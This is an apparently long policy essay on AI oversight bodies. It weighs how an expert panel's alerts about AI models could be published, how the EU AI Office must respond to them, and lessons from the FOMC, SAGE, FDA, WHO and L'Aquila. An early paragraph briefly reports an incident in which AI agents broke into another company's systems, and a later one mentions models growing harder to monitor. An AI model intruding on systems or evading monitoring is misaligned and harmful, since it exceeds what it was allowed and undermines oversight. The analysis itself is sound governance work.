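The usual arguments for privacy are that members speak more frankly, that companies' secrets stay safe and that criminals don't get instructions for causing harm. Each argument justifies keeping different things private. The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold some of the evidence, but not the names of a panel's members, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Candour is a reason to keep the discussion private. It doesn't justify withholding the conclusion, because members have had time to consider it and put it in writing.

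Some advice is easy to publish because it doesn't rely on secret information. On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released an assessment of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the assessment as an "advance unedited version", so the panel evidently preferred to publish early. But the panel has no power to obtain companies' documents, so it has fewer secrets to protect.

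### Published transcripts at the US central bank

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had recorded meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts of the tapes had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, and later committed to publishing all future transcripts after five years.

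Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tested whether he was right. It compared what members said when they thought nobody would ever read it with what the same people said after they learned otherwise. The study counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical model to sort the language into topics. Its main comparison followed 19 members from 1989 to 1997.

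| After members knew the transcripts would be public | Change in the average per member |
|---|---|
| Words spoken in the debate on interest rates | Up 30% |
| Separate statements in that debate | Down 16% |
| Questions asked in that debate | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited in that debate | Up 45% |
| Numbers cited in the earlier discussion of the economy | Up 53% |

Members gave longer speeches with more data and asked each other fewer questions, much as Greenspan had feared. These differences could have other causes, though. Economic conditions changed over those years, and after 1993 the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

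The researchers therefore also compared newcomers with colleagues who had about 20 more years' experience at the central bank. Newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations, so publication should affect them more, whereas changes in the economy affect both groups.

In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics than before, relative to the veterans, which suggests that they prepared more. In the debate on interest rates, where members have to respond to the chairman's proposal, newcomers made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and were slightly less likely to voice disagreement. Relative to the veterans, the number of questions they asked fell by about half of the average number that members had asked before the change.

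So publication made newcomers more diligent but also more timid. To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how often members took up topics that others had raised. After the change, newcomers had more influence on what their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, talked about. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. This is reasonable, but influence over topics is an indirect measure, and the study does not show whether the committee set better interest rates.

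Meeting in public could do both more harm and more good for the EU panel than for the central bank. All the panel's members are new to it, so many might become cautious, although someone like Yoshua Bengio has little need to build a reputation. Better preparation would help this panel more, because most of its members will vote on alerts that they did not help to write and are not paid to read. The results also suggest that the panel could publish members' prepared assessments under their names and keep the discussion that follows private. This might preserve most of the preparation while letting members ask more questions than they would in public.

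### SAGE and the cost of late disclosure

Secrecy about scientific advice caused problems for the British government in the spring of 2020. Its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had been advising ministers on COVID-19 since January. The government said it was "following the science", but it published neither the group's minutes nor the names of the scientists involved. In early April Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that the names were secret on security advice, to protect members' safety and shield them from lobbying.

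On 24 April the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. The government said he had only listened and occasionally asked questions, but nobody outside the meetings could check this. On 4 May the government published a list of participants, leaving out a few who did not want to be named. On the same day David King, a former chief scientific adviser, held the first meeting of a rival group called Independent SAGE and broadcast it online. The first large batch of official minutes followed on 29 May.

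SAGE kept meeting in private after that, but it began to publish its minutes regularly. They summarised the group's view and often its confidence, usually without attributing arguments to individuals. The minutes of 21 September 2020, published three weeks later, showed that SAGE had put a short lockdown at the top of a list of measures for urgent consideration. Ministers had chosen milder restrictions. They were entitled to weigh the economic damage differently, but once the minutes were public they could no longer suggest that the scientists had made the decision for them.

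Vallance had some reason to worry about members' safety. Well-known scientists received a lot of abuse during the pandemic, and in June 2021 two men accosted Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, in a London park. But keeping the whole group anonymous did not protect its members from suspicion, and the government released the names under pressure when it could have volunteered them in January.

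### What outsiders can demand to see

The EU secretariat's decisions about what to keep secret are not final. Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one it received from others. That covers an alert, and probably also a draft that failed to get 31 votes, if the secretariat has a copy. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend that deadline. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to court.

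The Commission must refuse a request for a document if releasing it would harm public security or personal privacy. It must normally also refuse if release would harm investigations, its own decision-making or companies' commercial interests. Covington's *CJEU adopts broad interpretation of emissions information that authorities must disclose* (2016) explains that commercial interests do not justify refusal if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 12 of the panel's regulation has no such override, so a citizen who requests a document might obtain information that the secretariat did not have to publish.

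While the AI Office is investigating an alert, it would probably cite the investigation as a reason to refuse to release documents. That argument is much weaker once the alert is closed, because there is no longer an investigation to protect. The courts have also been sceptical of vague claims that disclosure would harm decision-making. In a case about guidance on pesticides and bees, the Commission argued that releasing old documents would undermine its work on revising the guidance. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barrister represented the campaign group Pollinis, the Court of Justice called that risk "purely hypothetical" because nobody yet knew what the revision would contain.

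EU environmental law makes it easier to obtain safety studies of pesticides than safety tests of AI models. Companies cannot use commercial secrecy to block information on emissions into the environment, and in 2016 the Court of Justice read "emissions" to include a pesticide's effects on air, water, soil and plants (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016)). In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, refused to release companies' safety studies because they would reveal the owners' know-how and commercial strategy, as a judgment on BAILII recounts. An alert might rest on studies of this kind. The EU's General Court overturned the refusal in 2019 because the studies concerned emissions. A model's answers are not emissions into the environment, so anyone who wanted an AI company's safety tests could not rely on this rule and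 would have to prove an overriding public interest.

### The ruling on who wrote which comment

EFSA also lost the most important case on expert advisers, *ClientEarth and PAN Europe v EFSA* (2015), at the Court of Justice of the European Union. EFSA had drafted guidance on which scientific studies pesticide makers must include when they apply for approval, and asked outside experts to comment. Two campaign groups requested the comments in November 2010. EFSA eventually released them, along with the experts' names and declarations of interests, but removed the information showing which expert had made each comment.

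The Court agreed with EFSA on one point, that the link between a named expert and a comment is personal data, even though the expert was doing professional work and EFSA had already published the names and the comments separately. Under the data protection rules of the time, the campaigners therefore had to show that they needed the information. If they did, EFSA had to consider whether releasing it might harm the experts' legitimate interests.

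The Court of Justice was persuaded by a study showing that most of the experts in one EFSA working group had links to industry lobbies. To find out whether any of them had been biased, the campaigners had to know who had written which comments. Their general appeal to transparency was not enough to show that they needed this information, since openness has no automatic priority over data protection. A lower court had faulted them for not challenging any particular expert's independence, but the Court of Justice replied that they could hardly do so before they knew who had written what.

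EFSA argued that disclosure would expose its experts to attack. The Court wanted evidence of a specific risk in this case and found none. It added that if it accepted such a general claim, every EU authority that consulted experts on rules for business could make it too. Disclosure might even help the experts, by dispelling suspicion or giving them a chance to answer it.

EFSA then released the names, but it did not identify its own staff, and it attributed comments by member states' representatives only to their country, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA hands over names attached to expert comments* (2015). By then the campaigners had waited five years, and the guidance they wanted to scrutinise had been in force for more than four.

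The EU has since replaced the data protection regulation, but the newer one contains a similar test. The Commission therefore cannot safely promise members of the EU panel that their votes will stay secret. If a journalist showed that several members had ties to a rival of the company concerned, the ruling would support a request for the votes. The Commission could respond that EFSA's experts were paid, whereas panel members who start their own alert are not. The Court mentioned the pay, but its reasoning was mostly about the experts' influence on a measure that affects businesses, and an unpaid rapporteur may have just as much influence.

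The ruling would not by itself give anyone access to the alert, because EFSA had already released the comments and the only dispute was about names. The right also takes years to enforce, so it is of little use against a model that its maker may replace within months. In a later case about pesticide documents, ClientEarth went to court in August 2021 and did not get a hearing until July 2025. The public will therefore get information in time to act on it only if the panel and the Commission publish it voluntarily.

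### Publishing part of an alert

The most useful compromise is a public summary with a confidential annex. For Tern, the summary would name the model, describe the suspected danger, give the test results and state the test's weaknesses. The annex would hold the instructions given to the model, the full records and anything from the company's files. The rapporteur should write both before the vote, so that 31 members approve both. If officials wrote the summary afterwards, they could soften it.

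This option takes time because somebody, probably unpaid, has to write two documents, and the company may dispute the summary line by line. Readers must also take the annex on trust, which is hardest when it contains the decisive evidence. The summary should therefore list each omission and the reason for it, much as METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted its report.

Delayed minutes would show how the panel reached its view. If they were published after five years, as at the US central bank, every current member's term would be over and the AI model they discussed would be obsolete. A delay of about three months, with arguments summarised but not attributed, would be closer to SAGE's practice and would let outsiders correct a mistake while it still mattered. Members would be somewhat less candid, though, and may move the frank conversation elsewhere. One former governor of the US central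 bank recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Minutes can also be used as evidence in court, as they were after the L'Aquila earthquake.

The third option is to announce that an alert was issued without publishing its content. The Commission has already done something similar with its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It named the companies and described the questions but did not release the answers. According to Uuk, the questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

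But an alert is a more serious accusation than a question. If the Commission announced only that the panel had sent one about Tern, customers would be frightened without knowing enough to judge whether they should be. If the panel knew that every alert would make headlines, it would need stronger evidence to justify one and might send far fewer. The Commission could publish only the number of alerts, but with so few leading companies, reporters would soon start guessing which ones were involved.

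Full secrecy also has drawbacks, because it may not last. Suppose each of the 60 members has a 1% chance of letting slip that the panel is voting on an alert. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, before counting any officials. A leak does the company the same damage as an announcement, and the information is usually less accurate. Anyone trading the company's shares could also profit from knowing about an unpublished alert. EU law forbids trading on such information, but the temptation would remain until the alert became public. An FDA committee largely avoids this problem because everyone hears the discussion at the same time, and US exchanges often suspend trading in the company's shares on the day of the meeting.

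The panel could combine these options in its rules of procedure. It would keep an alert confidential for the two weeks the AI Office has to process it, then publish the summary whatever the office decided, unless the secretariat explained in writing why even a summary would be dangerous. It would publish unattributed minutes after three months. Once a year, it would publish the number of draft alerts that had failed to get 31 votes, without naming the models. That figure would do the companies almost no harm and would help outsiders interpret a year without alerts.

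## How regulators respond to panel findings

After the EU panel sends an alert, the AI Office decides how to respond. The panel has not sent one yet, so the evidence on how regulators treat unwelcome advice comes from the FDA and the WHO. The EU's rules show how much freedom the AI Office will have.

### Two weeks to decide

Under Article 19 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the AI Office must evaluate every alert and decide whether to launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. Those articles cover requests for information, evaluations of a model, and steps such as restricting its sale. The office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide. If it wants to launch a measure, it must first inform the AI Board. Otherwise it must close the alert.

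The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives. Read literally, the rule restarts the two-week deadline rather than pausing it. Suppose the panel sends its alert about Tern, the invented model, on 1 March. On 14 March the office asks for more detail about the simulated networks, and the drafters reply on 21 March. The new deadline is 4 April. Nothing limits how often the office can ask, so a reluctant official could keep an alert open for months with a series of reasonable questions.

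The regulation also leaves unclear who should answer questions about an alert. It directs them to "the requesting member of the scientific panel". That phrase makes sense in the rules on document requests, where it also appears, but an alert comes from a majority of the panel and has no requesting member. The panel would save time by naming someone in each alert to answer questions.

The regulation gives the office two weeks to launch a measure after an alert, but sets no date by which it must finish assessing the danger. The office can meet the two-week deadline by sending the company a short list of questions on the fourteenth day. The Future of Life Institute thinks the deadline makes alerts particularly useful for enforcement, which is true of the first step but not of the rest of the assessment.

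If the office launches a measure, the secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it. These can be the members who drafted the alert, who would know the evidence best. Choosing other members would give the Commission a second opinion, and the company could not complain that the same scientist had accused it and then helped choose the remedy.

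### What the Commission can make a company do

The European Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission needs an evaluation with worrying results before it can request measures to reduce a risk, but the article does not expressly require any evaluation before a recall, which is a much harsher step. The Commission would probably want one anyway, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a company would certainly challenge a recall in court.

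A company can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This suits a small office, because a negotiated fix may take weeks while a contested one takes years. The appointed rapporteur may be able to advise whether the commitments deal with the danger, but the panel as a whole has no vote on them.

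In July 2026 the European Commission adopted more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand as much access as the company gives its own employees, including to the model's weights, and can require the company to switch off logs that would show what the testers did. It can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. It must consider whether an evaluator has had a contract with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the people best able to do the work.

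The same rules allow interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. To use them, the Commission needs a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the company has infringed the Act. An alert might not support that finding, because a model can be dangerous even if its provider has followed every rule. A company might also dispute whether an implementing regulation can create interim measures, since Articles 91 to 93 don't mention them. If the panel thinks a danger is urgent, it should say which duty the company appears to have broken, although Article 90 doesn't require this.

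Regulators have a harder time dealing with older models, because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. An alert about one of these models could arrive before the provider has broken any duty.

### Designation after an alert

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk after the scientific panel issues an alert under Article 90(1), point (a).

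Article 52 appears to cite the wrong kind of alert. It refers to point (a), which covers a model that poses a concrete risk, but the obvious ground for designation is point (b), which covers a model that belongs in the systemic-risk class. Read literally, Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model after an alert that it is dangerous, but not after an alert that it belongs in the class. The amendments of July 2026 left the reference unchanged.

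Legislators almost certainly did not intend to limit which grounds for an alert can lead to designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* states that alerts are meant to make the AI Office aware of models that it should possibly classify as presenting systemic risk. Article 51 also refers to designation after an alert without limiting the ground for the alert.

The error should do little harm, because the Commission can read an alert issued on either ground and then designate the model on its own initiative. Drafters can avoid the argument by citing both grounds when the evidence supports them, as the draft about Tern does.

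Treating closed alerts as failures could also understate the panel's influence. The AI Office must close an alert if it launches no measure under Articles 91 to 93, but designation falls under Article 52. If an alert convinced the Commission to move straight to designation, the office would apparently have to close the alert even though it had succeeded. The office would probably avoid this by first asking the company for information, which it would want anyway in a case like Tern's, where the total training computation is uncertain.

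The Act sets no deadline for designation. Once a model is designated, its provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders could see Tern on it, but they would not necessarily learn that an alert had preceded the designation.

### Closing an alert without giving reasons

Article 19 does not expressly require the AI Office to explain to the panel or the public why it has closed an alert. The Commission's rules set stricter requirements for several less important decisions.

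| Decision | Explanation required | Must the AI Board hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a national authority's request for the panel's help | Reasons to the authority | No express duty |
| Refusing the panel's request for company documents | Reasons to the panel | Yes, in regular reports |
| Ending proceedings for a fine | A formal decision, after hearing any downstream business whose complaint started the case | No express duty |
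| Closing an alert | None | No express duty |

The panel should at least find out that an alert is closed, because the secure system for sending alerts must include a function for closing them, though a change of status on a screen would satisfy the regulation. If a complaint from a firm that builds its product on Tern led the Commission to open a case, the firm could get a hearing before the case was closed, but the 31 scientists behind an alert have no such right.

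This may be an oversight, because the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat and whoever drafted the regulation may have assumed that the Office and the panel would talk. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights offers some help, since it obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but the Commission could reply that closing an alert is an internal step that doesn't change anyone's legal position.

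The panel's rules of procedure do not bind the AI Office, so the panel cannot use them to make the office explain why it closed a matter. It could still make silence awkward. For example, the chair could write to the office after every closure to ask for reasons, and the panel could record whether it received any.

### When EU institutions reject scientific advice

The leading EU case on departing from scientific advice, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned an antibiotic in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people, making related medicines less effective.

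The EU's expert committee on animal nutrition had not supported a ban. In July 1998 it examined evidence from Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin, and concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health there. Danish officials then submitted a new study on live rats, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. The Council still banned virginiamycin, and Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban.

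The Court rejected all of Pfizer's claims on 11 September 2002, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the judges held that the committee could only advise. Its members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, and political institutions had to decide how much risk society should accept. Those institutions could act before the science was conclusive, but not on mere conjecture.

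The Court allowed an institution to disregard its experts' opinion only if it gives specific reasons and compares its findings with theirs. Its reasoning must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this condition partly because it had relied on much of the committee's own analysis. The judges looked only for a manifest error and did not decide which scientists were right.

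The ruling would most clearly help a company if the Commission were more cautious than its panel. For example, if the panel advised that Tern did not belong in the systemic-risk class and the Commission designated it anyway, the company could demand reasons comparable in scientific quality to the panel's. When the Commission closes an alert, it is instead less cautious than its panel, and there is no ban for a court to annul.

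The principle behind the ruling arguably still applies. The Court wanted to stop institutions from making arbitrary decisions about complex science, and dismissing a sound warning can be as arbitrary as acting on a bad one. However, the Act gives the Commission wide discretion, since it says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel also needs only a reason to suspect a danger to issue an alert, so a reply of comparable quality might be two pages on why the office found the test misleading. A court would probably expect at least a reply of that kind.

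The closure of an alert may be very hard to challenge in court. The company concerned would not want to sue. Campaign groups and individual panel members would struggle to show that the closure affected them directly and individually. National governments don't have to show this when they challenge the Commission, but they would need to persuade the judges that closing an alert has legal effects. They also might not find out about the closure, because the AI Office has to inform the AI Board, where they are represented, only when it plans to act.

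An easier route is to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. Any EU citizen or resident can do this. The Ombudsman cannot reopen an alert, but can ask the Commission to explain itself and criticise it publicly if it doesn't.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

Two large studies have compared FDA advisory committees' votes with the agency's later actions, and their results at first seem to disagree. One of them, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), covered 2008 to 2015. It included 376 voting meetings, mostly about whether to approve a new drug, and the FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*.

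When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees, it tended to be less willing than they were to approve a product. It reached a more restrictive decision in 23% of cases where the committee's recommendation was favourable, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided. The researchers found no link between disagreement and members' conflicts of interest or media coverage.

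Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings about drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action matched the advisory committee's vote in 88% of cases. The FDA approved new drugs after 97% of the votes in favour and about a third of the votes against, so in this study it seems more lenient than its committees.

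The studies cover different years and somewhat different products, but much of the difference in their results probably comes from how long the researchers waited before recording the FDA's decision. The agency often rejects an application, then approves it a few years later after the company has fixed a factory or run another trial. The invented figures below show how much the length of the wait can affect the results.

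| Committee's vote | Drugs | Approved within one year | Approved within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 100 | 77 | 97 |
| Against | 50 | 5 | 17 |

Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its committees depends on when their disagreements are counted. After one year, the FDA had disagreed with them on 28 of the 150 drugs (19%), and it was more cautious in 23 of those cases. After five years, it had disagreed on 20 drugs (13%), and it was more lenient in 17 of those cases.

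A company may produce better evidence for a drug after a negative vote, so a later approval does not always mean the FDA ignored its advisers. But because the agency usually approved such drugs without asking the committee again, nobody knows whether any new evidence would have changed the members' minds.

### Warnings about products already on sale

Most FDA committee votes concern products that patients cannot yet buy, but an EU alert will usually concern a model that people already use. A better comparison is a small group of votes in the study by Zhang and colleagues, from 27 meetings where committees considered safety actions such as adding new warnings or withdrawing a product.

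The FDA's response differed from the committee's advice after 13 of those 27 meetings, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*. After 12 of the 27 (44%), the agency did not take the recommended safety action within a year, though it may have taken some of these actions later. With so few meetings, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%.

The agency may have had good reasons in some of these cases. Even so, regulators have clear reasons to hesitate more over safety actions than over approvals. The FDA can keep a new drug off the market simply by withholding permission, but restricting an existing one means confronting the company, upsetting patients who rely on the drug and perhaps admitting that its own earlier decision was wrong. The AI Office will not have approved the models it investigates, so admitting a mistake should be less of an obstacle.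 But when an alert concerns a model that thousands of businesses depend on, restricting it will still mean confronting the developer and upsetting those businesses.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

Some agreement would occur even if the agency ignored the committee, so an agreement rate of 88% doesn't all reflect deference. If the committee and the agency each approved three-quarters of drugs at random, they would both approve 56% of the drugs and both reject 6%, so they would agree 62% of the time.

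The FDA and its advisory committee look at the same trial results, which makes them much more likely to agree. A drug that clearly works will win both the committee's vote and FDA approval, and the FDA might have approved it without a meeting. FDA staff also brief the committee and choose its questions, so the committee may agree with the agency because the agency persuaded it.

Detecting a panel's influence would require knowing what the regulator intended to do before it heard the advice. FDA briefing papers sometimes make the staff's view fairly clear. The most informative cases are those where the committee then votes against that view and the agency changes its position.

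A panel can also influence a decision that goes against its vote. In July 2025 an FDA committee voted against two drug combinations that included Blenrep, a treatment for a blood cancer, partly because of damage to patients' eyes. In October the agency approved one of the combinations, but for a narrower group of patients than the company wanted. In a study, this would probably count as a decision against the committee, although the members' concerns may well have shaped it.

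### Aducanumab

The best-known approval against a committee's advice was of aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that won only one vote out of eleven in November 2020. The committee had considered whether the drug slowed patients' decline. On 7 June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA decided this was enough.

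The FDA gave detailed reasons, but they concerned a question it had never asked the committee. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the study that found 88% agreement.

The drug then failed commercially. Biogen, its maker, initially charged about $56,000 a year. Some large hospitals refused to give it to patients, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Congressional investigators reported in December 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the committee. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the trial that was supposed to confirm the benefit.

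The committee did not stop the approval, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers a defensible reason to hold back. A confidential EU alert could not give outsiders such a reason. If the AI Office closed an alert about Tern without telling anyone, a hospital deciding whether to connect Tern to its computers would not know that 31 scientists had been worried.

The FDA handled the next drug of this kind more carefully. It gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, then asked its committee whether a new trial had confirmed a benefit. All six voting members said yes in June, and the agency granted full approval in July.

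### Consulting the experts less often

A regulator can avoid disagreeing with its expert advisers by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues found that the number of FDA drug advisory committee meetings fell by more than half between 2010 and 2021, even though the agency kept following most of the committees' votes.

The decline has continued since. In February 2025 the FDA cancelled the March meeting where its vaccine committee normally advises on strains for the next flu season, and chose the strains with other federal agencies instead. That September George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said he wanted to stop convening committees on individual drugs because he did not think they were needed.

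There is a reasonable case for fewer expert meetings, since they take months to arrange and many drugs raise no difficult question. The FDA has also begun to publish its rejection letters, so outsiders can read its reasoning. But these letters contain only the agency's view. Readers would not have learned from one that ten of eleven outside experts were unconvinced by the main evidence for aducanumab.

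The FDA can quickly overrule the committees that still meet. On 21 May 2025 one voted 5 to 4 against UGN-102, a bladder cancer drug, and the FDA approved it about three weeks later. This fits the earlier finding that divided committees have less influence. Fewer meetings also make agreement rates harder to interpret. Even if an agency follows expert advice as readily as before, agreement will fall if it consults its experts only when it is unsure and rise if it consults them only when it expects support.

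Panel members can start an alert without an invitation, so the AI Office cannot prevent alerts by not asking for advice. It could still ask the panel for less advice on other matters, which would leave members with less paid work and less knowledge of what AI companies were doing.

### The WHO and the mpox vote

WHO Directors-General have usually followed their Emergency Committees, including when a committee advised against declaring the 2018 Ebola outbreak an emergency. The exception was in 2022, when the viral disease mpox, then called monkeypox, began spreading in dozens of countries where it had been rare.

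In June 2022, the World Health Organization's emergency committee on monkeypox advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency despite the majority against it. By then countries had reported more than 16,000 cases, up from about 3,000 a month earlier.

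The International Health Regulations gave him that freedom. The committee's advice is only one of five things a Director-General must consider. The others are information from affected countries, the treaty's four questions about serious events, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, of international spread, and of disruption to international traffic. Tedros publicly went through all five and explained why he thought the outbreak met the criteria. His explanation would probably have satisfied an EU court applying the *Pfizer* test.

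Cases began to fall within weeks, and he ended the emergency in May 2023. Vaccination and changes in behaviour would have reduced cases with or without a declaration, so the decline does not show that he was right to overrule the majority.

He later declared an emergency over mpox in August 2024, on his advisers' recommendation, and another over Ebola in May 2026, before they had met.

The Director-General departed from the usual pattern twice, both times by taking more action, whereas the FDA mostly did less on safety than its committees wanted. This may be because a declaration takes the WHO little effort and its consequences fall mostly on governments, airlines and the affected countries, while a safety action requires the FDA itself to confront a company. The WHO had also been heavily criticised for waiting too long over Ebola and COVID-19.

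The AI Office is in much the same position as the FDA. Every alert it pursues takes staff away from other work and may lead to a dispute with one of the richest companies in the world. Closing an alert has almost no downside for the office until something goes wrong.

### Telling influence from cover

A regulator uses a panel as cover when it has already decided what to do and wants scientists to lend the decision authority or share the blame for it. The panel may then look influential, because the regulator follows its advice and praises it in public.

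*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of earlier research, suggests that the FDA uses advisory committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals, when they might embarrass it. The pattern fits this interpretation, but the agency may also skip second meetings because they take time and because staff who have studied new data for months honestly think they don't need one.

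A single decision is probably not enough to establish a regulator's motives. Some signs are more informative than others, but in the EU outsiders could see only a few of them.

| Sign | What it suggests | Could outsiders see it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator drops a plan it had already written down | The advice changed the decision | Rarely, because the plan would be internal |
| It questions the drafters closely before closing an alert | It took the warning seriously | Only if someone disclosed it |
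| Its reasons deal with the alert's main facts one by one | It considered the advice and disagreed | Only if it chose to publish them |
| It seeks advice after announcing its decision | It wants cover | Yes, if both dates are public |
| It cites the panel only when the two agree | It wants cover | Partly, since outsiders may not know about the disagreements |
| It treats the absence of alerts as proof that models are safe | It wants cover for doing nothing | Yes |

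The panel's role in the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic is modest evidence of its influence. The evidence would be stronger if it were known which questions the office asked only because of the panel.

Outsiders will not learn much for years from counting how often the AI Office acts on the panel's alerts. If the panel sends two alerts a year and the office acts on seven of the first ten, its underlying rate of action could still plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89% after five years. Outsiders would learn more if the office published a dated page on each alert, setting out what it had planned before the alert arrived, what it asked the alert's drafters, what it decided and why. The office could write most of that page from records it will need anyway if a company takes it to court.

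## Legal risks for the scientists who advise

Scientists who advise on a danger can face legal trouble whether or not they warn of it. Prosecutors may examine what they said if people die without a warning, and a company may seek compensation if they warn of a danger from its work that proves unreal. Italian courts spent years on a prosecution over a missed danger after an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila on 6 April 2009.

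### The meeting in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had shaken the area since the previous year. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 shocks in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March, including one of magnitude 4.1 on 30 March. Giampaolo Giuliani, who measured radon, a gas that seeps from the ground, was predicting a major earthquake. The regional civil protection office responded in a press release that it expected no further shocks. Neither claim had a sound scientific basis.

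The national Civil Protection Department, which prepares for disasters and informs the public about them, called six scientists and engineers to a meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March. Its deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, also attended. Shortly before the meeting, he told a television interviewer that the tremors were normal for the area and posed no danger. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, he added that scientists had confirmed to him that the situation was "favourable" because the tremors were "discharging energy". When the interviewer suggested that people could have a glass of wine, he agreed. In fact, small shocks release far too little energy to make a large one less likely.

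The experts believed nobody could predict an earthquake. At the press conference afterwards, De Bernardinis did not correct his interview, and said he expected no shock stronger than the ones people had already felt.

Many families in L'Aquila had a tradition of going outside after a strong shock, in case a worse one followed. Two strong shocks came on the night of 5 April, at 22:48 and 00:39. Neither was stronger than the shock of 30 March, so De Bernardinis seemed to have been right, and some people stayed indoors. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes how Vincenzo Vittorini remembered the reassurances and persuaded his wife and daughter to remain in their flat. Vittorini survived the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that struck at 3:32, but his wife and daughter died.

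### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged all seven men with negligent manslaughter and causing injury, as the judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012) records.

| Ruling | The six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 22 October 2012 | Convicted, six years in prison each | Convicted, six years in prison |
| Appeal court, 10 November 2014 | Acquitted | Sentence cut to two years, suspended |
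| Court of Cassation (Italy's highest criminal court), 20 November 2015 | Acquittals confirmed | Conviction confirmed |

Prosecutors accused the men of giving people unjustified reassurance, an LSE blog post explained, though much of the world's press reported the first verdict as the punishment of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The trial judge, Marco Billi, also criticised their analysis of the risk as "superficial, approximate and generic", according to ZME Science (2015). In 943 pages of reasons, he accused them of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the Civil Protection Department, Physics World reported. He sentenced them to prison, barred them from public office and ordered them to compensate victims' families.

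The popular account is wrong about the charge but partly right about Billi's reasoning. Crispi describes several legal scholars' objections to that reasoning. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, yet he expected the experts to have foreseen the risk of one. He did not appoint independent seismologists to establish what a better analysis could have told the public. If a better analysis could have told the public nothing more, it is hard to see how the experts' analysis caused anyone's death.

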